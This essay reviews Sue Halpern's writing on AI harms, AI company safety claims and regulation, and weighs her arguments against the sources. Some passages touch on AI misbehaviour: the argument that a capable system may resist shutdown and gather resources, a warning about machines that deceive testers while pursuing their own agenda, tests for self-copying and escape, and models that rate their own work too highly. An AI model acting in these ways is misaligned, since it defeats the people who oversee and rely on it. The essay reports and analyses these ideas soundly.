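# Sue Halpern on AI risk, industry safety claims and regulation

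## Who Sue Halpern is, and how she read the AI warnings of 2015

Sue Halpern is an American journalist and novelist who writes about technology and politics, chiefly for The New York Review of Books and The New Yorker. She has a doctorate in political theory from Oxford, according to Seven Days' *Sue Halpern*, a review of her 2025 novel in the Vermont newspaper. She is scholar-in-residence at Middlebury College in Vermont and a former staff writer at The New Yorker, according to BookBrowse's *Sue Halpern*, last updated in June 2025, though some biographies still list the New Yorker job as current. Most of her long arguments about technology take the form of book reviews. She reviewed four books on privacy in 2018, four on AI in 2021 and another four in 2024, according to the list of essays in The New York Review of Books' *Sue Halpern*. In these reviews she often restates an author's point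 in her own voice, so it takes some care to tell which claims are hers.

Halpern's writing on AI is part of a long dispute over which dangers should come first. The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and campaigners who give priority to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Much of their technical work is on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Their critics give priority to present harms, the damage AI already does through biased decisions, deepfakes, lost jobs, surveillance and pollution.

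Many people care about both catastrophic AI risk and present harms. The disagreement is about where scarce money and political attention should go. People who put catastrophe first argue that nobody could reverse a loss of control, so it makes sense to prepare even if the odds are low or unknown. People who put present harms first answer that AI is already hurting people, and that talk of all-powerful future machines makes today's companies look impressive and distracts from their conduct. Safety researchers fear a machine that does something nobody wanted, while critics of present harms more often worry about one that does what its owner wanted at someone else's expense. Halpern has mostly written from the critics' position, though in 2015 she thought the warnings about powerful AI worth quoting at length.

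### What she brought from privacy and Facebook

Her suspicion of technology companies began with how they make money. In "Are We Puppets in a Wired World?" (The New York Review of Books, November 2013), she described free e-mail and search as bait for personal information. She cited an estimate that a user's data cost about half a cent to buy, while the average user was worth $1,200 a year to the online advertising business. The passage that matters most for AI is about prediction in parole decisions, where half of US states already used some kind of predictive data analysis. Halpern argued that algorithms reflect the biases of the people who write them, so anyone who relies on their predictions hands power to those people. A prisoner whom the software wrongly marks as a future offender has little recourse. She added that companies such as Google and Facebook sometimes bias their algorithms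 on purpose to benefit themselves.

In two essays written after her first long piece on AI, Halpern supported this suspicion with a record of broken assurances. "The Known Known", in The New York Review of Books of 27 September 2018, follows Facebook after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained at least 87 million user profiles. Facebook apologized and said it had tightened its data-sharing rules in 2014. Two months later, by Halpern's account, it admitted that at least two hundred other apps had had access to user data. Shortly before the European Union's strict new privacy law took effect, the company moved 1.5 billion profiles from Ireland to California, where it could follow what Zuckerberg called the "spirit" of the law without being bound by it. "Money trumps privacy," Halpern concluded. She did not expect much from Congress, but she ended with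 some hope in new privacy laws in Vermont, California and Colorado.

Her fullest account of company promises is "Apologize Later", a review of two documentaries about social media in The New York Review of Books of 17 January 2019. The title comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who says in one of the films that it is more useful to make things happen and apologize afterwards. Halpern lists in order Facebook's statements about Russian interference in the 2016 election. A month after the vote, Zuckerberg said he could not imagine that Facebook had much influence. In April 2017 the company published the findings of an internal investigation without mentioning Russia, although it already knew of the Russian campaign. Five months later it put the Russian advertising at only $100,000. In October it admitted that Russian material had reached nearly 126 million people.

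She then looks at a new rule that Facebook wrote for itself, which required buyers of political ads to document that they were American citizens. Facebook did not check whether the person managing an ad had bought it, and reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, found a dozen campaigns whose stated sponsors did not exist. In an early instance of his public calls for regulation, Zuckerberg told a senator that he would support the Honest Ads Act, a bill to reveal who pays for online political advertising, while his company lobbied hard to kill it. A congressional staffer said one reason was that Facebook believed it was already doing voluntarily what the bill would require. This is the usual argument for self-governance, meaning safety rules that companies write and enforce themselves, and Halpern had just described such a rule failing. Her case against Facebook is strong, but it applies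 to AI developers only to the extent that they face the same pull between growth and caution, which she had not yet tried to show.

### Automation and the people who own it

Halpern's early essay on AI, "How Robots & Algorithms Are Taking Over", appeared in the 2 April 2015 issue of The New York Review of Books. It reviews *The Glass Cage*, a book by the technology writer Nicholas Carr about how automation affects the people who come to depend on it.

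She opens with a 2013 forecast by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who looked at seven hundred kinds of work and predicted that machines could take nearly half of all US jobs within twenty years. Loan officers, receptionists, paralegals and taxi drivers were among the most exposed. Even computer programmers had about a 50 percent chance of losing their work to machines. Frey and Osborne were estimating how susceptible occupations were to automation, not how many people would end up unemployed.

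Halpern acknowledges that such forecasts have a poor history, even though it weakens her case. John Maynard Keynes coined the phrase "technological unemployment" in 1930 and thought the condition temporary. President Roosevelt warned in 1935 that the economy might never reabsorb displaced workers, but unemployment fell from nearly 24 percent in 1932 to under 5 percent a decade later. President Johnson convened a commission on automation in 1964, and by the time it reported in 1966, the country was close to full employment. Halpern argues that this time is different because computers were entering every part of life faster than earlier machines had. That is a weak reason to discount eighty years of failed predictions, and she concedes that US unemployment was below 6 percent as she wrote. She replies that the headline rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work or taken worse-paid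 jobs. That is true, but the rate also left them out in earlier decades, when similar fears passed.

In 2015 Halpern is sceptical about who profits from AI, but she accepts many claims about the machines themselves. She repeats without question Volvo's prediction that its cars would be "crash-free" by 2020, which turned out to be wrong.

Halpern argues that automation rewards the owner of a system more than the customer, though companies tend to present the customer as the one who benefits. Jeff Bezos, for example, gains more than the Amazon shopper. Because the purpose of automation is to replace labour, she writes, some workers must lose whenever it succeeds, at least for a time. In car plants, a human spot welder cost about $25 an hour and a robot $8. She quotes Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two MIT economists who favour automation, as saying that progress may leave many people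 behind, and adds that it may benefit just a few. As evidence, she cites four decades of stagnant US wages alongside soaring profits, and the fact that six of the fifteen richest Americans owned digital technology companies.

The figures are consistent with her claim but don't prove it. Wages began to stagnate long before the software she describes, and six more of those fifteen fortunes belonged to the Walton family, who own Walmart. Halpern herself says that Walmart's notoriously low wages made people cheaper than warehouse robots. Owners can take most of the gains with or without AI, but automation also reduces the number of workers they need, which removes much of labour's bargaining power.

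The rest of the case is Carr's, and Halpern largely endorses it. He uses the word "deskilling" for the way people lose ability when they hand tasks over to machines. He reports that an average airline pilot has the controls for about three minutes of a flight, and one researcher found that pilots' manual skill decays quickly without regular practice. Doctors who leave X-rays to software may likewise lose their judgment or never acquire it. As people's skills weaken, they need the software more, which weakens their skills further. Halpern admits that aviation is an awkward example, because automation has made flying safer overall. To show what work means to people, she also cites a finding that death rates among older men with steady work histories rose by 50 to 100 percent in the years just after they lost a job. She uses it to counter the view, which she attributes to Google's Larry Page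 among others, that automation will free everyone for leisure.

### Her reading of the open letter

Late in the review, Halpern turns to an open letter released three months earlier, on 11 January 2015, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce existential risks. The institute's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), presented the letter as the work of top AI researchers. Halpern introduces it as a "call to conscience" from more than a hundred Silicon Valley luminaries, led by Elon Musk, together with scientists such as Stephen Hawking. She also cites Musk's phrase about summoning the demon and Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race.

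Neither remark appears in the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which is short and mild. It says that AI may help to end disease and poverty, that there are "potential pitfalls", and that researchers should work on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". Musk was not an obvious leader either. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, described the first signatories as more than seventy AI scientists and safety researchers, and named Musk well down the list, as one of the centre's own advisers. He played a larger part four days later, when he gave $10 million for the kind of research the letter proposed, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. Still, Halpern was right that the industry was well represented.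 The founders of DeepMind, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and research directors from Google and Microsoft all signed.

Halpern quotes the letter at length and finds in it both hubris, on the part of the people programming everyone's future, and a useful admission that without some kind of oversight they may produce a golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend that escapes its maker's control. She also asks who "we" are when the signatories say that AI systems must do "what we want them to do". Carr thinks it should be the public, but Halpern answers that the signatories have reserved that role for engineers, because they treat safe AI, like AI itself, as an engineering problem. She grants that only the designers can build controls into a system, but she does not think that designing it entitles anyone to decide what those controls should be for.

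She supports the charge with three quotations from the research agenda that accompanied the letter. She reads its aim of maximizing AI's economic benefits while "mitigating adverse effects" such as unemployment as putting money first and people second. She calls a question about how to define "autonomy" in a ban on autonomous weapons a semantic dodge. She also objects that the agenda discusses giving machines human values without specifying which values, or whose, and overlooks how far values depend on culture and carry bias. She returned to the letter in 2021.

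### What the research agenda contains

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped found the institute, wrote the agenda. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the printed version, appeared at the end of the year, months after Halpern's review. It may differ in places from what she read, but it contains all the phrases she quotes, nearly word for word.

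Two of her three quotations look different in context. The line about economic benefits leads into questions about wages, minimum wage law, taxation, the social safety net and a basic income. Russell and colleagues warn that losses from automation may fall along lines of race, class and gender, and they insist that unemployment is not the same as leisure, which is Halpern's own point against Page. They also cite Frey and Osborne, whose forecast opens her review. She cuts off their question about defining autonomous weapons before they ask whether anyone could enforce such a ban. They go on to ask how to keep specific human beings liable for what the weapons do, and whether oppressors would favour them. A treaty to ban something needs a definition of it, so the charge of a "dodge" is unfair.

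The broad form of Halpern's charge is wrong. Russell and colleagues say this research needs legal scholars, political scientists and ethicists as well as programmers. Two sentences after the passage Halpern quotes, the letter calls the work "by necessity interdisciplinary" and names economics, law and philosophy.

Her third quotation is better. The agenda covers economics, law and ethics only in the half on short-term research. The other half deals with systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and its four headings are engineering terms (verification, validity, security and control). It discusses values under validity, the problem of a system that meets its formal requirements and still behaves badly. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can dump its dirt on the floor and collect it again,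 forever. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so for powerful systems they suggest methods by which a machine would learn values. In one, inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes somebody's actions and infers what that person is trying to achieve.

A machine that learns by watching people would learn different things from an employer than from an employee. Russell and colleagues write of "our own values and preferences" but do not say how a machine should choose among people who disagree. Halpern's question applies here and to alignment in general, since a system can faithfully pursue its developer's intentions and harm everyone else.

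A safety researcher could fairly reply by drawing on an argument about control that is in the same half of the agenda and that Halpern does not discuss. A capable system will do worse at almost any task if someone switches it off or assigns it a new one, so a system that picks the most effective actions has a reason to prevent both. For similar reasons, it may gather resources that are useful for many purposes. None of this requires malice or a wrong choice of values at the start. If the argument is right, whether a system will follow anyone's instructions is as urgent a question as "whose values?", for a parliament as much as for a company. Russell and colleagues did not claim to know how likely such systems were. They compared the research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. But solving the control problem would not resolve Halpern's concern, because her review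 is mostly about the owners of these machines, and a machine that reliably obeys makes its owner more powerful.

In the last paragraph of her review in The New York Review of Books, Halpern calls it naive to think government competent to control the development of AI, because its many parts have different aims. She also rules out business, which she describes as self-interested and resistant to regulation, and says the people are on their own. Yet a page earlier she says AI needs some kind of oversight, and she has left nobody to provide it. Martin Marty, a historian of Christianity who discussed her review in his Sightings column *Human Work in the Robots' Future*, asked whether politics or industry could be trusted to guide "us" at all. Russell and colleagues were less pessimistic about government in their research agenda, and in 2015 they had more ideas than Halpern about what it might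 do. They raised the possibility of national standards for the trade-offs that self-driving cars make, and cited a proposal by the law professor Ryan Calo for a Federal Robotics Commission. They presented these as questions for further study, and mentioned the public mainly as something for experts to "engage".

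## 2021: Superintelligence as science fiction, and the harms she put first

Halpern returned to the subject six years later in "The Human Costs of AI", a review of four books in The New York Review of Books of 21 October 2021. *Atlas of AI* is by Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University. *We, the Robots?*, by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, is about regulation, and Kevin Roose's *Futureproof* is about working alongside machines. Erik J. Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. Halpern draws on Crawford and Chesterman for much of her account of present harms, and on Larson for her reasons not to fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

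Halpern starts by returning to the 2015 open letter, whose demand that AI do "what we want" had first led her to ask who "we" were. By 2021 more than eight thousand people had signed it, and this time she looks at their names. Most were academics, she says, but they included researchers at Palantir, a surveillance company that helps US immigration authorities round up undocumented immigrants. Other signatories were the leaders of Vicarious, a robotics company that boasted of cutting its clients' labour hours by more than half, and the founders of Sentient Technologies, which later became part of Cognizant, a supplier of underpaid content moderators to Facebook. Halpern suggests that the phrase "what we want" may be the most significant thing in the letter, and she follows it with a long list of what people already wanted from AI, from plant-based burgers to an assassination in Iran.

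This is guilt by association, and the link from Sentient to Facebook's moderators is especially thin. A Palantir researcher can sincerely want AI to be safe. But the signatures do support a better criticism than the one she made in 2015. The letter left open who was to benefit, so a company could endorse "beneficial" AI without giving up a single product.

### Biased systems and the people they misjudge

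In most of Halpern's examples, bias comes from the data. A machine-learning system finds statistical patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, so if people discriminated in the past, the system is likely to discriminate too. By her account, Amazon's developers built a program to score software engineers' résumés and trained it on those of people the company had hired over ten years. Almost all of those people were men, and the program recommended only men. Chesterman describes an audit of another résumé screener, in which the two best predictors of job performance were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school.

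Halpern cites a study of three major facial recognition systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their error rate was about 1 percent for white men, but for darker-skinned women it was nearly 35 percent in two systems and 21 percent in the third. She blames developers who trained their systems mainly on faces like their own.

She then turns to Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested for stealing nearly $4,000 of merchandise from a store. Software had matched grainy surveillance photos of the thief to Williams's driver's licence. Both men were heavyset and Black, but they had no other resemblance, and no physical evidence connected Williams to the crime. Halpern attributes the arrest to a badly trained system, but the study she has just cited doesn't establish that. Guessing someone's gender is a different task from finding one face among millions of licence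 photos, and even a well-trained system can fail on a blurred picture. The police also chose to treat a possible match as enough for an arrest. Her example supports rules about how police use software at least as strongly as it supports better training data.

Halpern describes a feedback loop in policing. Los Angeles used AI to help decide where to send patrols, often based on where police had recorded the most crime. More officers in a neighbourhood made more arrests for minor offences, which then became a reason to send even more. After an arrest, a judge might consult software that estimates the risk of reoffending from the records of people with similar backgrounds. Halpern cites a 2016 ProPublica investigation of more than seven thousand arrests in Broward County, Florida, and reports that the county's system was twice as likely to label Black defendants future criminals.

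ProPublica's narrower finding was that, among people who did not reoffend, the software had wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made the software, answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both can be true, because when two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, no imperfect score can have both the same error rates and the same meaning for each group. Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. Halpern doesn't discuss the dispute, but it supports her claim that the designers of such systems have already made judgments that judges and parole boards mistake for neutral ones.

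Other examples in the essay involve secrecy. Lemonade, an online insurer, said it collected more than 1,600 pieces of data on each customer but didn't say what they were, and it looked for signs of fraud in videos that customers had to submit with their claims. In "The Coming Tech Autocracy", her 2024 review in The New York Review of Books, Halpern adds the example of an algorithm that directed more health care to white patients than to Black ones because it used past spending as a measure of need. She also asks there how anyone can appeal to a machine that will always give the same answer. Applicants rejected by secret software may never learn what to dispute, because they can't ask it for reasons as they could ask an official.

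### Minerals, energy and low-paid work

In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford (2021) makes a broader argument that Halpern finds persuasive. People talk about AI as though it were made only of code and data, and call the computers that run it "the cloud". Crawford starts instead at a lithium mine in Silver Peak, Nevada, because laptop and phone batteries contain lithium. She had used the same approach in an earlier project on the Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. She told MIT Technology Review (2021) that she spent two years tracing the device's supply chain, from mines and smelters to e-waste tips in Malaysia, Ghana and Pakistan.

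Crawford's argument also covers labour. She finds exploited workers at every stage, including people who label images and audio clips for pennies a task to train AI systems. In Amazon's warehouses, she writes, people are there to do the "fiddly tasks that robots cannot". Companies advertise the result as the work of a machine, and the workers get little pay or credit.

Halpern repeated these points after ChatGPT appeared. Her New Yorker article *What We Still Don't Know About How A.I. Is Trained* (2023) cites a report in Time that contractors in Kenya earned at most two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of torture and child abuse for OpenAI. The outsourcing company disputed some of Time's figures. Halpern's 2024 review also discusses Meta's moderators in Kenya and includes estimates of large language models' carbon emissions and water use.

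The environmental numbers are the weakest part of her evidence. In 2021 she wrote that building and training a single language system produced about five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car. The blog post *The Carbon Cost of Machine Learning* notes that this estimate included neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many possible designs. That makes it a poor guide to the emissions from an ordinary training run. Another of her figures, that computing could produce 14 percent of greenhouse emissions by 2040, covers the whole industry. In 2024 she gave an estimate that training GPT-4 had three hundred times the carbon footprint of training GPT-3. OpenAI never published the hardware or computing power used for GPT-4, as Halpern had complained a year earlier, so outsiders had little to base such a comparison on.

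Her complaint about secrecy has held up better than the numbers. Axios' *AI's climate impact is still a black box* (2025) reported that outsiders were still "effectively just guessing" at that impact in April 2025, partly because companies would not release data. Local effects are easier to see than global ones. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that a Chilean court halted a planned Google data centre in 2024 after residents protested about its water use.

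### Why she did not fear superintelligence

Halpern considers the common fear that AI will take people's jobs reasonable. Another common fear is that AI will reach human-level intelligence and then outwit everyone, which she writes "remains, thus far, the stuff of science fiction".

"Thus far" leaves room for her to change her mind, but the argument she takes from Larson leaves much less. He says researchers are "picking low-hanging fruit", and that success at narrow tasks is no progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human ability across most intellectual work. In Farsight's interview *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth*, he says that machine learning relies on induction, or learning from prior examples, which can never produce general intelligence or common sense. Tech Monitor illustrates the weakness with a turkey that the philosopher Bertrand Russell made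 famous. The farmer feeds the turkey at nine every morning, so it concludes that he always will, but on Christmas Eve he cuts its throat instead.

People use induction too, but they also make conjectures from context and experience, according to the publisher's summary of Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. Philosophers call this abduction, or reasoning to the best available explanation. Someone who sees a wet street under a clear sky may guess that a pipe has burst, even if they have never seen a burst pipe. Larson says nobody has any idea how to program abduction.

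Halpern finds the case convincing. She argues that human intelligence comes from a wide range of experience, in a body and among other people, while a machine has only its dataset and so cannot "jump domains". For example, Aiva, a program that composes music, can't drive a car, and AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, can't play chess.

The chess example was already out of date. DeepMind had followed its AlphaGo with AlphaZero, a program that used one method to learn Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero only partly answered Halpern's point, because it still needed separate training for each game. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was a harder case for her. In the same essay, she asked it to write about the future of humanity and called the result vacuous, which was fair. But GPT-3 could attempt almost any kind of writing from a few lines of instruction,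 so it had already begun to cross the boundaries that she said machines couldn't.

Her conclusion also doesn't follow from her premise. Even if Larson is right that machines don't reason as people do, they could still be dangerous. The 2015 research agenda's argument about control depends on how well a system pursues a goal, and a machine might do that well without reasoning like a person.

By the end of 2023, Halpern's own reporting contradicted the claim about domains. In her December New Yorker article, *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (2023), she reports that chatbots write code, summarize legal documents, pass the bar exam and are starting to diagnose illness. She objects that they don't understand what they say, and calls them "stochastic parrots", a phrase from the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors for systems that string words together by probability with no grasp of meaning.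 She had made much the same objection to GPT-4 in March, reporting that it had turned the librarian heroine of one of her novels into a man just out of prison.

Halpern sounds less confident in *A New Generation of Robots Seems Increasingly Human* (July 2023), which says there is "no doubt" that AI will give robots skills that "match, surpass, or replace our own". Near the end, she advises readers to keep some of the caution found in old stories about robot revolts. She then closes with Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, who warns of machines that give testers the answers they want while developing their own agenda. He says this sounds like sci-fi but unfortunately isn't. Halpern doesn't mention that she had used "science fiction" to dismiss a similar fear two years before.

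### The argument in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz ("Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

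Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than a century and a half, so it was not low-hanging fruit. Claude is also a general model that people use for programming and office work, which refutes the claim that a machine can't work outside the domain it was built for. Larson could reply that mathematics suits computers unusually well, because a program can check each step and reject the mistakes. That may explain why progress came there first, but he and Halpern made no exception for mathematics.

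A result published three days before the proof is more favorable to them. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Graded against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying which findings were important.

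Larson would recognize those faults, since picking out what matters in an unfamiliar situation is close to what he means by common sense. They are evidence that AI still lacks some abilities an employer expects of a good researcher. They don't prove Larson's claim, which Halpern accepted, that machine learning can never acquire those abilities. A model that scores 82 percent against a professional standard is far more capable than the systems she described in 2021, and her reasons for expecting a permanent limit no longer hold, given the systems built since.

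Her claim that chatbots don't understand anything is harder to test. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick criticizes the biologist Richard Dawkins for deciding in 2026, after long conversations with Claude, that it understood his unpublished novel and was conscious. A correct proof can't settle whether a machine understands, but it does show that we can't infer much about what a machine can do from whether it understands. Halpern made that inference too easily.

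The present harms in her essay don't depend on any of this. Williams's arrest would have been just as wrongful if the software could also prove theorems, and the contractors in Kenya read the same material however capable the finished model became. Newer systems may make fewer biased errors than the ones she cites, but somebody has to measure that for each system and use.

Halpern thought the main danger was that people would "voluntarily cede" their curiosity, compassion and autonomy to "a narrow, algorithmically driven vision of what counts". Her best evidence is a Canadian study, which she takes from Chesterman, of lawyers and judges who used risk-assessment software. They did not think it especially reliable, but many favoured it, partly because they were less likely to be blamed if a decision went wrong. In 2015 she had worried that doctors would lose their skills to machines, but avoiding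 blame gives judges a reason to rely on software even if they keep theirs.

This problem gets harder as machines improve, because it is less easy to say that a judge should overrule software when it is usually right and overruling it takes time and courage than when it produces a crude risk score. Epoch also found that the models tended to rank their own output above better work by people. An employer who lets such a model decide whose work is good would be handing over the kind of judgment Halpern wanted people to keep.

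## 2023: AI company leaders ask Congress for rules

Halpern wrote several articles about AI for The New Yorker in 2023, after ChatGPT had turned large language models into a mass-market product. These models learn to produce language from vast amounts of text. In three of the articles, she judges companies' safety claims by what the companies are willing to disclose or give up.

### OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4

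"What We Still Don't Know About How A.I. Is Trained" came out in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. In its "GPT-4 Technical Report", OpenAI published the model's exam scores but not its size, the computing power used to train it or the contents of its training data. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It had been more open in 2020, when its paper on GPT-3 listed the main collections of text used to train that model.

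Halpern argues that the secrecy undermines the safety OpenAI says it protects. Outsiders who don't know what went into a model can't judge whether it is safe, so they have to take the company's word. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, gave a technical reason for the same worry at a Senate hearing two months later. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), he said that if a test question was already in the training data, the model may have memorized the answer, so a good score is weak evidence of how it will handle something new. Testers can't tell whether this has happened unless they can see the data.

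The safety argument for secrecy has some merit, since publishing full instructions for building a model would help careless or malicious developers as well as honest critics. But it justifies withholding details only from the public, not from inspectors. Marcus suggested an enforcement body that could examine models and their data even if the public could not.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also told the Senate in writing that external experts had looked for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4 before its release. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. This weakens Halpern's argument a little, because outsiders can learn something about a model's safety without its data, although OpenAI chose the testers and decided how much they saw.

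### Altman before the Senate

Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Halpern's article on the hearing, "Congress Really Wants to Regulate A.I., but No One Seems to Know How", appeared on 20 May.

She goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI said it would not release the full version of GPT-2 because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. So the company had known about these dangers for four years when it asked Congress for help with them, and in the meantime it had put a far more capable system on the market. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A defender could call that a careful staged release, though OpenAI alone decided both to withhold the model and to release it.

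At the hearing, Altman said government intervention would be "critical" as models became more powerful. Senator Dick Durbin called the occasion historic and said he couldn't recall large corporations ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Halpern points to a precedent, comparing Altman with Mark Zuckerberg, who had asked for rules while Facebook paid lobbyists to resist them, as it had with the Honest Ads Act.

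Later events partly support the comparison. That July, as Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was starting work on AI legislation, few members of Congress had technical expertise and technology companies were already lobbying, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023). When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) called this "worlds away" from his earlier proposal for a federal agency to license and audit AI models.

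The change was smaller than it sounds, because in 2023 Altman had already warned that regulation might slow American industry and let China get ahead. The change also doesn't prove that he was insincere at first. Marcus, who was sitting beside him, told the senators that Altman's fears were plainly genuine. Halpern's comparison can still hold, because a chief executive may believe that AI is dangerous and still run a company that fights whichever rule would cost it most.

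Her headline drew criticism from the left. Common Dreams' *Mainstream Media Gives Congress an Unearned Redemption Arc on AI* (2023) cited it as an example of press coverage that portrays Congress as wanting to act and lacking only the knowledge. Common Dreams objected that many of the legislators involved owned shares in big technology companies and so had a reason to avoid regulating them. Ignorance was also an obstacle. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would "run circles around" them unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

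### Model licensing and who would benefit

Altman's main proposal was model licensing, which would require a government permit to build or release powerful AI models. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman listed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, safety standards with tests for dangerous capabilities, and audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

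He told another senator that the law could define the models that need a licence by how much computing power goes into them, which is easy to measure. He preferred to define them by what they can do, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs.

Halpern finds licensing "not, on its face, a bad idea" but potentially self-serving. A licence requires tests and lawyers that an established company can afford but a new competitor may not be able to. Marcus raised the same concern at the hearing, calling it regulatory capture, which means an industry gaining control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. He feared rules that kept out small companies and changed nothing else. Senator Josh Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and proposed letting people harmed by AI sue instead. Earlier in the hearing, Kennedy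 had asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules himself, which is one way capture can begin. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

Altman wanted the strictest rules to apply to OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, with lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects. A company that only wanted to shut out small rivals would be unlikely to ask for that, but licensing would still apply to any rival that grew large enough to threaten OpenAI. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that having only a few companies at the frontier had dangers but also benefits, because the government would have fewer to watch. That may be true, but the argument also serves OpenAI's interests as one of those companies.

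People who put catastrophic risk first can argue for licensing without relying on Altman's motives. Lawsuits and fines come after the harm, and they deter only a company that expects to be around to pay. If a model helped somebody make a pandemic virus, or spread copies of itself beyond its developer's reach, no penalty could undo the harm. Someone therefore has to check such a model before its release, and the developer shouldn't have the final decision. Marcus, who had no stake in OpenAI's success, also supported a licence. He wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs, in which the developer has to show that the benefits outweigh the harms, followed by monitoring and the power to recall a product.

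This answers Halpern's suspicion well. OpenAI's interest in licensing is a reason not to let the company write the thresholds, but a licence is meant to prevent the same dangers whoever proposes it.

The thresholds are hard to write. Blumenthal and Hawley later proposed that companies register with a new agency before developing "sophisticated general-purpose AI models" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Understanding AI's *Regulating AI won't be easy* pointed out that none of those terms had a rigorous definition. A limit on computing power is precise, but Altman acknowledged that it would have to change as developers found more efficient methods.

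A stronger objection, for someone with Halpern's priorities, is that OpenAI's main proposal would not have covered its existing products. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for later systems on the way to AGI, not for what models could do at the time. IBM's Montgomery, who wanted rules for particular uses of AI and doubted the need for a new agency, warned against failing to hold companies accountable for harm they were already causing. Her warning was sound, although IBM had its own interest in regulating uses, since such rules fall partly on the customers who deploy a system.

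### Her proposal to withdraw the models

Altman told the senators that manipulation and disinformation before the 2024 election were among his greatest concerns. Halpern notes that OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibited high-volume political campaigning, take effect only after somebody violates them. She proposes that OpenAI withdraw its models until they cannot manipulate voters.

Some of OpenAI's safeguards were meant to prevent misuse. The company had trained GPT-4 to refuse certain requests, and said it refused prohibited ones more than 99 percent of the time. But the model had to identify a request as harmful before it could refuse. Senator Amy Klobuchar described asking ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and where voters should go instead. The tweet it wrote sent them to a made-up address on Elm Street. Altman answered that OpenAI monitored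 its users and could detect someone who produced such tweets in large numbers. This monitoring is useful, but it catches a campaign that has already begun, which supports Halpern's description.

Her proposal is a good test of how seriously Altman took his own warning, since he had suggested that a model able to manipulate people's beliefs should need a licence while selling one that he feared could do it. But it is unworkable as a safety standard, because any model that can write a persuasive letter can write a misleading one, and no test could show that it would never sway a voter. Altman also argued for releasing imperfect systems so that people and institutions could gain experience with weak models before strong ones arrive. He said that a company that built a very powerful system in secret and released it all at once would do more damage.

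Marcus made the more practical suggestion that developers release a model to a million or ten million people before offering it to a hundred million, so they could find some of the problems while they were still small. He also said he would have temporarily withdrawn Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, after it advised a journalist to get a divorce. A regulator could enforce a rule requiring such withdrawals, because it would apply after a failure and wouldn't require proof that a model will never fail.

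### The pause letter and Biden's order

In "The Year A.I. Ate the Internet", from December 2023, Halpern returns to the pause letter, an open letter the Future of Life Institute published in March. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, according to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). They quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might "at some point" be important, and answered, "That point is now."

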